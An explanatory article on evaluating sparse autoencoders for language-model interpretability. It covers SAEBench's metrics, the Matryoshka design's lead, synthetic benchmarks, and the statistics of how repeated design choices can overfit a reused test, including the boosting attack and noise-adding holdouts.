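# Overfitting interpretability tools to a fixed benchmark through repeated design choices

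## What are sparse autoencoders, and how are they scored?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to interpret the inner workings of a language model. It takes a long list of numbers that the language model computes partway through its processing and rewrites it as a sum of a few components, each ideally representing something a person can name. Researchers have proposed many SAE designs and compare them on public benchmarks.

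Suppose a team wants to improve on the best existing kind of sparse autoencoder. It scores forty variants on the same benchmark and publishes the top scorer's lead over the old method. None of the variants trained on the benchmark's test data, but the lead could still have several sources. The winner may be better at interpretation, or it may have had a lucky run, because the scores are noisy. It may also happen to suit the particular texts, concepts and language model in the benchmark, in which case part of the lead would vanish on new material of the same kind. We can't tell these cases apart from the score alone. The likelihood of the last case depends on what goes into a score and how much of that stays the same between attempts.

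### Activations, neurons and dictionaries

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In Pythia-160M, a small open model popular with researchers, an activation has 768 numbers. These numbers encode the model's working state, but they are hard to interpret directly.

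Early attempts to understand networks by finding which inputs activate single neurons, or hidden units, went badly. Researchers kept finding neurons that seemed to respond to several unrelated things, which they call polysemantic. The most famous, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata recalls how bleak the figures for language models looked in 2023. In Anthropic's study of a one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on the study's interpretability rubric, and researchers on an OpenAI project could make sense of about 1.7% of neurons by their most generous measure.

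The usual explanation is superposition. A model has more concepts to represent than dimensions, so it stores them along directions that overlap a little, and each neuron helps represent many concepts. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes dictionary learning as a response to this problem that expands the neurons into a larger set of components, each closer to having a single meaning.

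Sparse autoencoders are a popular way of doing dictionary learning. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, write the basic version in three lines:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E\,x + b_E)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_D\,h + b_D$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

The encoder, on the first line, multiplies the activation $x$ by a matrix $W_E$, adds an offset $b_E$ and applies ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The output $h$ has one entry for each of the SAE's units, called latents, and there are far more latents than there are numbers in $x$. The decoder, on the second line, rebuilds the activation by adding together the columns of $W_D$, each scaled by its entry in $h$. Each column is a direction, and the full set of directions is called the dictionary.

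Training minimises the third line, the loss. Its first term grows as the rebuilt activation $\hat{x}$ gets further from the original. Its second term grows with how strongly the latents fire in total, which keeps most latents at zero for most tokens. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. L0 is the average number of latents that fire on one token, and researchers mostly work with values between 20 and 200. Training uses no labels, so no one specifies in advance which concepts the dictionary should contain.

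Many of the later designs change how the network achieves sparsity. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* that the penalty in the basic loss also shrinks the latents that should fire. TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the K strongest latents for each token. BatchTopK applies that limit across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for firing and sets any latent below it to zero. Matryoshka adds up the loss over nested portions of the dictionary, so the first latents must rebuild the activation on their own, then a larger group that includes them must do the same, and so on up to the whole dictionary. This pushes general concepts towards the front.

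Each design also has a dictionary size, a sparsity target, a learning rate and other settings, so forty variants is a modest number. Karvonen and colleagues trained seven designs at three dictionary sizes and six target sparsity levels, which makes 126 SAEs for one layer of one model.

### Scoring without an answer key

Scoring a dictionary is hard because nobody has a list of the features that a language model really uses. Researchers therefore use proxy metrics, measurable scores that stand in for the quality they care about. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind doubt whether a model even has a set of "true concepts" for a dictionary to find.

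The oldest proxy is the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. A common measure of reconstruction, "loss recovered", replaces the language model's original activation with the rebuilt one and measures how much worse the model predicts the next token. A score of 1 means the predictions are no worse, and 0 means they are as bad as when the activation is replaced with zeros. At the same sparsity (L0), a higher score is better.

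A dictionary can score well on this proxy without being interpretable. Karvonen and colleagues note that an infinitely large dictionary with one latent firing per token could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly and explain nothing. A more ordinary failure is feature absorption. Every pig is a mammal, so a dictionary with a "pig" latent can be sparser if its "mammal" latent doesn't fire on pigs. This improves the loss, but the "mammal" latent no longer represents all mammals. Similarly, a latent for words starting with S might fire on 95% of them and miss an arbitrary 5%.

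SAEBench, released in December 2024, is the standard attempt at a broader evaluation of sparse autoencoders. Three of its eight metrics are loss recovered, first-letter absorption, and unlearning. The unlearning metric tests whether suppressing certain latents removes a model's knowledge of dangerous biology without harming its answers on other subjects.

Sparse probing tests whether single latents track concepts that people chose beforehand. To test for sentiment in Amazon reviews, for example, the evaluation finds the latent whose average activation differs most between positive and negative reviews, trains a simple classifier on that latent alone, and measures its accuracy on held-out reviews. If one latent tracks sentiment, accuracy will be high, even though the SAE was trained without sentiment labels.

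Automated interpretability uses a language model, GPT-4o mini, as the judge. The judge receives passages on which a latent fires and writes a description of the latent, such as "names of rivers". It then receives fourteen new passages in shuffled order, ten drawn at random and four chosen because the latent fires on them, and uses the description to predict which ones activate the latent. The score is the accuracy of these predictions over a sample of 1,000 latents.

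RAVEL, which Karvonen and colleagues adopted from earlier work, tests whether someone can edit one fact without changing related facts. The evaluation copies the values of selected latents from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris" and lets the language model continue. With a good dictionary, the model will place Paris in Japan but still complete "People in Paris speak the language" with "French". The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others.

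Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts from a classifier that somebody has deliberately spoiled. Its training set contains only male professors and female nurses, so it learns a mixture of profession and gender. The evaluation identifies the latents that contribute most to a separate gender classifier, typically twenty of them, sets them to zero, and tests the spoiled classifier on a balanced set with all four combinations. The score is

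$$S = \frac{a_{\text{repaired}} - a_{\text{spoiled}}}{a_{\text{ideal}} - a_{\text{spoiled}}}$$

Here $a_{\text{spoiled}}$ is the spoiled classifier's accuracy at predicting profession before the latents are set to zero, $a_{\text{repaired}}$ is its accuracy afterward, and $a_{\text{ideal}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier that learned profession directly. With made-up accuracies of 60%, 75% and 90%, respectively, the score is 0.5, because the repair closed half the gap between the spoiled and ideal classifiers.

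Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to several classes. For example, the evaluation trains one classifier for each of five professions and then zeroes the latents that matter most for "dentist". The dentist classifier should get much worse, while those for accountants, architects, attorneys and filmmakers should hardly change. The score compares the average damage to the intended classifier with the average damage to the others.

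### What stays the same from run to run

All the classifier-based metrics follow standard machine learning practice by scoring classifiers on data held out from training. Each probing task, for example, has 4,000 training examples and 1,000 holdout examples. But the examples and concepts come from the same sources for everyone who uses the benchmark.

| Metric | Fixed material |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Text from OpenWebText |
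| Absorption | First letters of the words in the model's vocabulary |
| Unlearning | Multiple-choice questions on dangerous biology, with four unrelated subjects as a control |
| Automated interpretability | Text from The Pile, with GPT-4o mini as judge |
| Sparse probing | 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets: Bias in Bios (professions), Amazon Reviews, Europarl (languages), GitHub (programming languages), AG News (topics) |
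| RAVEL | Cities (country, continent, language) and Nobel Prize winners (country of birth, field, gender) |
| SCR | Four pairs of professions, such as surgeon and psychologist; four pairs of product categories, such as books and CDs |
| TPP | Five professions and five product categories |

Bias in Bios and Amazon Reviews appear in three of the eight rows, so the metrics are less independent than they appear. The language models are also fixed. Karvonen and colleagues compared designs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, and layer 8 of Pythia-160M.

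SAEBench's code is public, so researchers can run the evaluations on their own machines and see every score, and nobody limits or counts their attempts. After a one-time set-up, all the evaluations together take a little under two hours per SAE on a single NVIDIA RTX 3090, a graphics card sold for gaming PCs. Karvonen and colleagues wanted evaluations fast enough for "rapid research iteration", and they list tuning training settings among the benchmark's uses, so a team that scores forty variants and keeps the best is using SAEBench as intended.

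### The Matryoshka result

The original study's main finding was that reconstruction is a poor guide to the other metrics. On Gemma-2-2B, the Matryoshka design reconstructed activations less well than TopK and BatchTopK at a given L0, but it scored best on five of the eight metrics: absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. Hierarchical designs like this led by 30–40% on absorption and SCR. The lead also widened as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, because most designs got worse at separating concepts while Matryoshka generally got better.

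Matryoshka's advantage holds mainly for L0 between 40 and 200, and often disappears above that. The SCR advantage also did not appear on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the model's small size, since it probably represents concepts such as professions only weakly, and they based their main comparisons on Gemma-2-2B. Their explanation is reasonable, but it leaves the best-known result in SAE evaluation resting largely on one layer of one model. Results from these two models alone cannot show whether Matryoshka dictionaries are better at disentangling concepts in general or only on material like Gemma's layer 12.

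### A benchmark with known features

The true features of a real model are unknown, so some experimenters test sparse autoencoders on synthetic activations, which they generate from features they have chosen. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) does this at a much larger scale than earlier toy experiments, some of which had fewer than ten features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built it partly because they found SAEBench's scores too noisy to distinguish small improvements.

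Their standard model has 16,384 features, each a direction in a 768-dimensional space. To make one activation, the generator selects which features fire, draws a strength for each, and adds up their directions scaled by those strengths, plus a constant offset. About 34 features fire at a time. Some are common and most are rare, as with words in a language. Many are arranged in a hierarchy, in which a "golden retriever" feature could fire only when "dog" does, and siblings such as "dog" and "bird" never fire together. Some features also tend to occur together. Because there are far more directions than dimensions, the directions overlap considerably, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate is about as much as a billion features would overlap in Gemma-2-2B.

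They recommend training SAEs with 4,096 latents on this data, a quarter of the number of features. The shortage is deliberate, since they assume that dictionaries for real models are also too small. Two scores then compare the dictionary with the truth. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) concerns directions. It pairs each latent with a different true feature, choosing the pairing that makes the total similarity as high as possible, and averages the similarity, measured as the absolute cosine of the angle between the two directions. A perfect match gives 1. The F1 score concerns firing. It treats each latent as a detector for the feature it most resembles and combines precision, the share of the latent's firings that are correct, with recall, the share of the feature's firings that the latent catches:

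$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

No design came close to a perfect score. Matryoshka did best, with a peak F1 of about 0.88, while ordinary classifiers with access to the labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. As on SAEBench, Matryoshka had the best latents but poor reconstruction. Because the synthetic data doesn't involve biographies, reviews or Gemma, this agreement makes it harder to believe that Matryoshka's lead on SAEBench is purely an accident of SAEBench's materials. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built hierarchy into their data, which the Matryoshka design is meant to handle. The ranking held when they varied the depth of the hierarchy and other settings.

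Matching Pursuit SAEs showed the opposite pattern, with the best reconstruction but poor F1 and MCC. These SAEs pick latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before picking the next. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the features in fewer dimensions, the SAEs' reconstruction improved while their match with the true features got worse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call this overfitting, but it comes from optimizing the loss during training, not from repeated use of a benchmark.

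The SynthSAEBench paper acknowledges that real models may contain phenomena nobody has thought to simulate, and that nobody knows the right number of features or amount of correlation to use in synthetic data. It recommends that researchers try out ideas on SynthSAEBench and then confirm them on benchmarks like SAEBench. SynthSAEBench can generate unlimited new activations, but its standard version always draws them from the same 16,384 features with the same statistics. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) has since used the known features to check the metrics themselves.

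### Where the research stands at the end of 2026

Researchers have become less enthusiastic about SAEs since SAEBench came out. In 2025 Smith and colleagues announced that their Google DeepMind team was deprioritising fundamental SAE research. They had tested whether SAEs help to detect harmful requests, including requests disguised by tricks that were absent from the training data. A plain linear classifier on the activations was nearly perfect. A classifier on a single SAE latent could not fit the training examples, and one on about twenty latents fitted them but did distinctly worse on the new tricks. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also found that simple methods without SAEs could match several of the apparent successes of SAEs. By December 2025 the DeepMind team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering altogether, as *A Pragmatic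 Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains.

Anthropic followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) writes that the company's team used to focus on understanding networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, the programme SAEs belong to. Its priorities have shifted towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. There are also newer tools for the same job as SAEs. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description.

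A more basic challenge comes from Goodfire, where Cammarata now argues that the early evidence for superposition was misread. Based on preliminary audits, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B, a modern language model, have one main job (strictly, 90% of "poles", since a neuron's positive and negative firing are counted separately). *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) presents the technical case. If they are right, much of the original reason for training SAEs disappears. However, Cammarata calls the idea a working hypothesis and warns that the percentage depends on what one counts as a single job.

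People still build and use SAEs. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 included a new variant from its fellowship programme, and the October survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues covers 138 studies of SAEs in language processing. Smith and colleagues called for less hill-climbing on sparsity and reconstruction and more effort on known defects, not for an end to the work. They cited Matryoshka as an encouraging design because it made progress on problems such as feature absorption, which SAEBench measures with a first-letter task.

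## How can a reused test mislead when nothing is trained on it?

A team that tries forty variants on SAEBench uses the scores to decide which design to keep, and often what to try next, so the published design depends on the test items even though nothing was trained on them. How much this can inflate the score depends most on whether the team fixed its list of designs before seeing any scores.

### True score and measured score

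Take a benchmark with $n$ test items, and write $s(f, z_i)$ for the result of design $f$ on item $z_i$. In sparse probing, an item might be a product review, with a result of 1 if the classifier gets the sentiment right and 0 if it gets it wrong. The measured score is the average over the items in the benchmark. The true score is the average over an endless supply of items from the same source, or population, $P$:

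$$\hat{S}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(f, z_i) \qquad\qquad S(f) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}\,[\,s(f, z)\,]$$

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) defines the same two quantities for machine learning competitions, as losses rather than scores. When the gap, $\hat{S}(f) - S(f)$, is positive, the benchmark overstates how well the design does.

A design's true score is only the score it would get on unlimited material of the same kind, so it can be excellent even when the metric has nothing to do with interpretability.

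If a team picks one design without looking at the test items, the gap between its measured and true accuracy is ordinary sampling error, centred on zero. With 1,000 independent yes/no items and an accuracy near 50%, the standard deviation of this error is $\sqrt{0.25/1000}$, or about 1.6 percentage points. Error bars account for this error, but they are no longer enough once someone chooses between designs by comparing their measured scores.

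### Picking the best of a fixed list

Suppose the team writes down $k$ designs, scores each once and publishes the highest score. Even if all $k$ designs have the same true score, the winner's measured score will almost certainly be higher than that, because the team chose that design for its high measured score. Statisticians call this selection bias, or the winner's curse. It also occurs when people search for the best prompt for a language model. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes the bias in that case to reporting the score of a system that is a product of the benchmark data.

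The bias has a limit that is easy to work out. For a single fixed design, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance of a gap larger than $\varepsilon$, in either direction, at no more than $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. With $k$ designs, the chance that at least one of them has such a gap is at most $k$ times as large:

$$\Pr[\text{some gap exceeds } \varepsilon] \;\le\; 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

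Solving for $\varepsilon$ shows that the largest likely gap is of order $\sqrt{\log k / n}$, which grows slowly as more designs are tried. With 1,000 items and a 5% risk of being wrong, the upper bound on the gap is 4.3 points for one design, 6.4 for the worst of 100, and 8.0 for the worst of 10,000. Blum and Hardt also proved that no method of estimating the best score can guarantee an error of smaller order than $\sqrt{\log k / n}$, even when the list of designs is fixed in advance.

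*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) points out that an analyst can easily correct for selection bias when the full set of candidates is known and independent of the holdout set. For a public benchmark that people run on their own machines, the full set is seldom known, but independence is the larger difficulty.

### When the next design depends on the last score

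Hardly anyone develops a sparse autoencoder by testing a list of designs fixed in advance. A team sees that a lower learning rate improved the absorption score, so it lowers the rate further. Then it drops a loss term that seemed to lower the RAVEL score. This is adaptive reuse, because earlier scores on the holdout set shape what the team tests on it next. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, explains that the classic guarantee for holdout scores assumes the model is independent of the holdout data, and that a team breaks this assumption as soon as it changes the model in response to a score. One of Hardt's examples is a company's internal benchmark for testing improvements before deployment, which is close to how a research group uses SAEBench.

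The bound for a fixed list fails here because the second design depends on the first score, and the first score depends on which items are in the test. The argument works again if we list every design the team might have tried. Hardt and Recht do this with a tree in their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). The root is the first design. Its score on $n$ yes/no items can take $n+1$ values, and each value would have led the team to some second design, so the root has $n+1$ branches. Each of those designs also has $n+1$ branches. After $k$ rounds the tree contains roughly $(n+1)^k$ designs.

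The tree describes how the team would react to any scores it might see, so it doesn't depend on the test items, and the bound for a fixed list applies to the whole of it. Replacing $k$ by $(n+1)^k$ turns $\log k$ into $k\log(n+1)$, and the possible gap grows to

$$O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{k\,\log (n+1)}{n}}\right)$$

For 100 rounds and 1,000 items, the guarantee is now that the gap is below 59 points, which is useless on a yes/no test. But this is only an upper limit, and it doesn't show that anyone could produce a gap near that size.

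### A hundred lists of random guesses

A contestant with no skill can get surprisingly close to the correct answers on a reused test. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 yes/no items, coin tosses determine the correct answers, which the contestant never sees. The contestant submits 100 lists of random guesses and learns the percentage correct for each. The true accuracy of every list is 50%, as is that of anything the contestant could make by combining them.

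The 100 scores scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. The best of them is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so the contestant's best list scores about 54%, a gain of four points from selection alone.

To do better, the contestant uses all the lists. A list that scored 48% is wrong on 52% of the items, so swapping every yes and no raises its score to 52%. The contestant flips every list that scored below 50%. On average, a normally distributed number lies 0.8 standard deviations from its mean, so after the flips the average list scores $50 + 0.8 \times 1.6$, or about 51.3%.

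Then the contestant takes a majority vote of the 100 lists on each test item, tossing a coin for ties. On average, 51.3 of the 100 votes on an item are right, with a standard deviation of 5 across items. The majority is right unless the count falls more than 1.3 votes below average, which is about a quarter of a standard deviation. A normally distributed count stays above that line about 60% of the time, so the vote scores about 60% on the test.

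On 1,000 new items it would score 50%, because its guesses are unrelated to the new answers and the flips that helped on the old items are no better than chance on the new ones.

The same calculation gives a general formula. As long as $k$ is well below $n$, the vote's measured accuracy is about

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

The vote pulls away from the best single list as the number of submissions grows:

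| Random lists submitted | Best single list | Flip and vote | True accuracy of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 53% | 50% |
| 100 | 54% | 60% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 79% | 50% |

The contestant gets a ten-point gap nearly every time. If the contestant had fixed the vote and the 100 lists in advance, the chance of a gap that large would be below one in two million, by the bound for a fixed list.

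The contestant got all of this information about the answers from the scores. A score of 52% means that the list agrees with the answer key on 520 of the 1,000 items, so its guess on any given item has a 52% chance of being right instead of 50%. This is a very weak hint, but it covers every item, and the contestant has 100 independent hints like it. The vote combines all 100, while keeping only the best list would discard 99 of them.

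The contestant made 100 decisions about whether to flip, each based on a test score. Those decisions work just like a model's parameters, and the contestant fitted them to the test set by hand. The test can therefore mislead even though nothing was trained on it.

Blum and Hardt called this trick the boosting attack, after a technique for combining many weak predictors into a strong one. Their version discards the lists that score below half instead of flipping them, which would give about 57% in this example. They proved that the attack produces a gap of order $\sqrt{k/n}$, which matches the upper limit from the tree apart from a logarithmic factor. The attack works even with rounded scores if the rounding error is at most about $1/\sqrt{n}$. Kaggle, the best-known host of machine learning competitions, rounded its public scores to five decimal places, which would protect only a test with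 more than ten billion items. Blum and Hardt also simulated a competition with 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 determined the public ranking. The attack's final submission scored far above chance on those 4,000 labels but stayed at chance on the other 8,000.

The attack needs very little adaptivity. The contestant can write all 100 lists before seeing any scores, and only the final vote depends on the results. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) make the same observation in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* about their stronger attack, which gives more weight to the more accurate lists. In principle, one large sweep followed by one combined design is enough to overfit the benchmark, so a team can't rule out the problem just because it went back to the benchmark only once.

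### From random guesses to design choices

Nobody develops sparse autoencoders by submitting random guesses, but an example by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, looks more like ordinary work. An analyst has $n$ samples with $d$ measurements each, and wants a weighted sum of the measurements that comes out as high as possible on average. For each measurement the analyst checks whether its average in the data is positive or negative, and gives it a positive or negative weight to match. Every step is sensible. But in the example all the measurements are noise centred on zero, so every possible weighting has a true score of exactly 0. The analyst's weighting has an expected measured score of

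$$\sqrt{\frac{2d}{\pi n}}$$

With 100 measurements and 1,000 samples, that is about 0.25, or eight times the standard error of a weighting chosen in advance.

A researcher does something similar when they settle a hundred small options in a training recipe by choosing whichever setting scored slightly better. Each difference may be well within the noise, so no single choice looks like overfitting, but together the choices add up to a convincing lead. The comparison is loose, because real options also have real effects and they interact. Still, making only small changes does not rule out overfitting if there were many of them and the same test decided each one.

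In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) ran a version of the boosting attack on saved results from four real benchmarks for language models. Their attacker submitted random "routers", which send each prompt to one of two language models, and then combined the routers by majority vote. The attacker made 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others, and saw a router's scores on the separate tasks only if no earlier submission had beaten it on every task. Even so, in 95% of trials on average, the final router ranked first on the reused half of the data but not on the held-out half.

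When the attacker could see only new records in the overall average, the figure was 49%. This matters for suites like SAEBench that report many metrics side by side, because a design that sets no overall record can still be the best under some weighting of the metrics, which reveals something about the test items. Allouah and Duchi proved that this effect can be severe. For a fixed number of metrics, the test size needed to track the best score under every weighting grows only with $\log k$, but once the number of metrics is of order $\log k$, the required size is of order $\sqrt{k}$. They did not establish how often this problem arises in ordinary development.

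### What theory says about the worst case

The boosting attack works against a benchmark that reports plain averages. A benchmark could report something else, and a body of theory from 2014 onwards asks how much that could help. In the general version of the problem, an analyst asks for the averages of various functions over a population, and an algorithm answers using only $n$ samples. Each question may depend on all the earlier answers. Asking for a design's score is one such question. Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015), in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, compare how many samples it takes to keep the error of all $k$ answers below $\alpha$. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, the results are:

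| How the analyst asks, and what the algorithm reports | Samples needed | For $k$ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions fixed in advance, plain averages | $\log k / \alpha^2$ | $9/\alpha^2$ |
| Adaptive questions, plain averages | $k / \alpha^2$ | $10{,}000/\alpha^2$ |
| Adaptive questions, averages with added noise | $\sqrt{k} / \alpha^2$ | $100/\alpha^2$ |

The last row comes from the 2014 paper by Dwork and colleagues, which found, surprisingly, that making each answer slightly less accurate on the sample can make the whole series of answers more accurate about the population. They did this by adding noise, a method borrowed from differential privacy, which is a way of publishing statistics so that the output would be almost equally likely if any one person's data were different. An analyst who sees only such answers can't learn much about any particular test item, and so can't fit a design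 to it. With added noise, a fast algorithm can answer about $n^2$ adaptive questions, compared with about $n$ for plain averages. A much slower algorithm can answer a number that grows nearly exponentially with $n$. This work soon led to more practical tools, such as Thresholdout and the Ladder, which limit what a benchmark reveals.

They also show that if $k$ questions come in $r$ batches, and each batch depends only on answers to earlier batches, a suitable algorithm needs about $r \log k/\alpha^2$ samples. Testing forty designs in one sweep would then take far fewer samples than testing them in sequence. This protection comes from the algorithm, which divides up the test data and checks for overfitting. SAEBench reports plain scores, which allow the boosting attack to succeed after the analyst adapts to earlier scores just once.

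Hardt and Ullman (2014) proved in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* that no computationally efficient algorithm for reporting results can accurately answer more than about $n^3$ adaptive questions from every possible analyst. Steinke and Ullman (2014) lowered this limit to about $n^2$ in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*. The noise method can answer about that many, so it is close to the best possible. Both results assume, as is standard in cryptography, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

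In Hardt and Ullman's proof, the analyst asks questions to work out which items are in the sample. The questions follow a fingerprinting code, a pattern invented to trace pirated copies to the buyers who leaked them. Any accurate series of answers reveals one item in the sample, and the analyst then repeats the procedure without that item. Encryption prevents the answering algorithm from learning anything useful from the questions. Once the analyst has identified nearly the whole sample, they can easily ask a question on which the sample misrepresents the population.

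This analyst tries to make the answers wrong and already knows the population that the questions are about. Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia (2023) object in *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model* that someone with that knowledge would have little reason to ask. They therefore studied a version in which one party chooses the population and another, who has no inside information, asks the questions. The limit of about $n^2$ still holds, although the proof needs the stronger assumption that public-key cryptography is possible. This is still a worst case, because the analyst is still trying to make the answers wrong.

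The boosting attack assumes much less. Its analyst only has to submit guesses and combine them by score, with no cryptography or knowledge of the population. But its ten-point gap depends on the analyst knowing nothing about the answers. Feldman and colleagues point out that real analysts start with a good model, so the $n$ that matters is the number of items still in doubt. If a contestant already knows 800 of the 1,000 answers, 100 random submissions on the other 200 will raise the overall score by about 4 points instead of 10.

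The worst case therefore shows how much damage adaptive reuse could do, but it is not a forecast. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers more than one hundred competitions, and its results suggest that developers who are honestly trying to improve a method usually do far less damage than that.

### Four ways to lose a lead

Suppose the best of a team's forty variants beats Matryoshka by three points on sparse probing, but another group tries the new design on its own material and finds no advantage. This discrepancy has at least four possible explanations, which need different remedies, so it doesn't by itself show that the team overfitted the benchmark.

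Chance selection is the easiest explanation to check. Training and evaluation both involve random numbers, so the top variant may have won by luck. The team can evaluate the same sparse autoencoder again with another random seed to measure the noise from reseeding, and then train the design again from scratch. If the lead shrinks on the old benchmark, with the same reviews and concepts, the team had picked a lucky run.

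A design can also score well because it happens to suit the test items. A new seed won't reveal this, because the same reviews are used each time. The best of forty equally good designs should score about 2.2 standard deviations too high if their errors are independent, and less if they tend to fail on the same items. Selection alone would therefore produce a drop of that size on new items.

The reseeding check does not detect adaptive overfitting, a term also used in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). The majority vote in the example scores 60% on the old items every time the contestant submits it. To detect the overfitting, the team needs a fresh test set, made by the same procedure as the old one but with material that could not have influenced any design choice. For sparse probing, the new set needs new concepts as well as new texts, since the choices may have come to suit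 the particular professions and product categories in the benchmark.

A smaller lead on the fresh test set doesn't prove that repeated design choices overfit the benchmark, because ordinary selection also shrinks the lead. Comparing designs gives better evidence. If repeated choices caused the overfitting, variants from late in tuning should drop more on the fresh set than early variants do, and more than designs written down before anyone saw scores.

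Sometimes a design keeps its lead with a new seed and a fresh test set, yet its dictionary is still no easier to interpret. The design has then raised its true score, but the metric is invalid because it doesn't track the quality people want. Methodologists call this a failure of construct validity, the subject of *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025). More test items of the same kind will only confirm the gain more precisely. An independent check on the quality itself, such as a test on synthetic data with known features, reveals the fault. On SynthSAEBench, for example, Matching Pursuit dictionaries had excellent reconstruction but matched the true features poorly.

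The last possibility is that the population changed because the other group used a different language model, layer or kind of text. The lead would then hold on fresh material from the original source but disappear on the new source. Matryoshka's lead on spurious correlation removal may be an example, since it was missing on Pythia-160M.

A score can drop on a new test set because the data changed, which is easy to mistake for adaptive overfitting. Even a carefully rebuilt test set can differ slightly from the original. When researchers made new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs, accuracy fell by 3–15% on the first and 11–14% on the second. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of this drop to a shift in the data. Designs that nobody tuned on the benchmark help separate the two causes, because if their scores fall as far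 as those of heavily tuned designs, the new material is probably just different or harder.

Several of these causes can act on the same result. The three-point lead might shrink by one point with a new seed, by another with new reviews and concepts, and by the last on Pythia-160M. Only the point lost on new reviews and concepts could be due to adaptive overfitting, and ordinary selection might explain part of that loss.

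## How large is the sample in an interpretability benchmark?

The bounds on selection and adaptive reuse all depend on $n$, the number of test items. Sparse probing has 35,000 holdout texts, 1,000 for each of 35 tasks, but they cover only 35 concepts from five datasets, so $n$ could be 35,000, 35 or 5. For a single design not chosen by its score, Hoeffding's inequality with a 5% risk of error limits the gap between measured and true accuracy to 0.7 points if $n$ is 35,000, 23 points if it is 35, and 61 points if it is 5. The last figure is far too pessimistic, since the inequality assumes only that scores lie between 0 and 100%, but the choice of $n$ clearly matters.

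The right $n$ depends on what the result is meant to generalize to. A team can count texts if it only wants to know how a design would do on more Amazon reviews in the same product categories. It has to count concepts to learn how the design would do on concepts outside the benchmark, and models to learn how it would do on other language models.

### Counting SAEBench

Whoever builds a benchmark for sparse autoencoders picks a language model and a layer, some concepts, and texts that contain those concepts. For some metrics they also pick which latents to inspect. At each of these levels they could have picked something else that would have served just as well, so each level is a sample with its own size. The appendix in which Karvonen and colleagues describe their settings gives most of the counts for the metrics that use chosen concepts:

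| Metric | Items scored | Concepts | Source of the concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 1,000 texts per task | 35 classes | 5 datasets |
| SCR | 1,000 texts | 8 pairs of classes, 2 unwanted attributes | 2 datasets |
| TPP | 1,000 texts | 10 classes | 2 datasets |
| RAVEL | 3,000 test examples | 6 attributes | 2 kinds of entity |
| Absorption | A fifth of the all-letter tokens in the vocabulary | 26 first letters | 1 kind of concept (spelling) |
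| Unlearning | Multiple-choice questions | 1 subject | 1 question set |

The eight sub-tasks in the SCR row provide weaker evidence than eight independent tests would. They use different professions and products, but the unwanted attribute is always gender in the biographies and always sentiment in the reviews. A dictionary that happens to have clean gender latents therefore has an advantage in four of the eight.

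The sample size for sparse probing depends on whether you count datasets, subsets or tasks. SAEBench splits its five datasets into eight subsets of up to five classes, and each class becomes one yes-or-no task, for a total of 35 tasks. These tasks are not independent. Within a subset of languages, for example, "is this French?" and "is this German?" use similar texts, and a text in one class can't be in the other.

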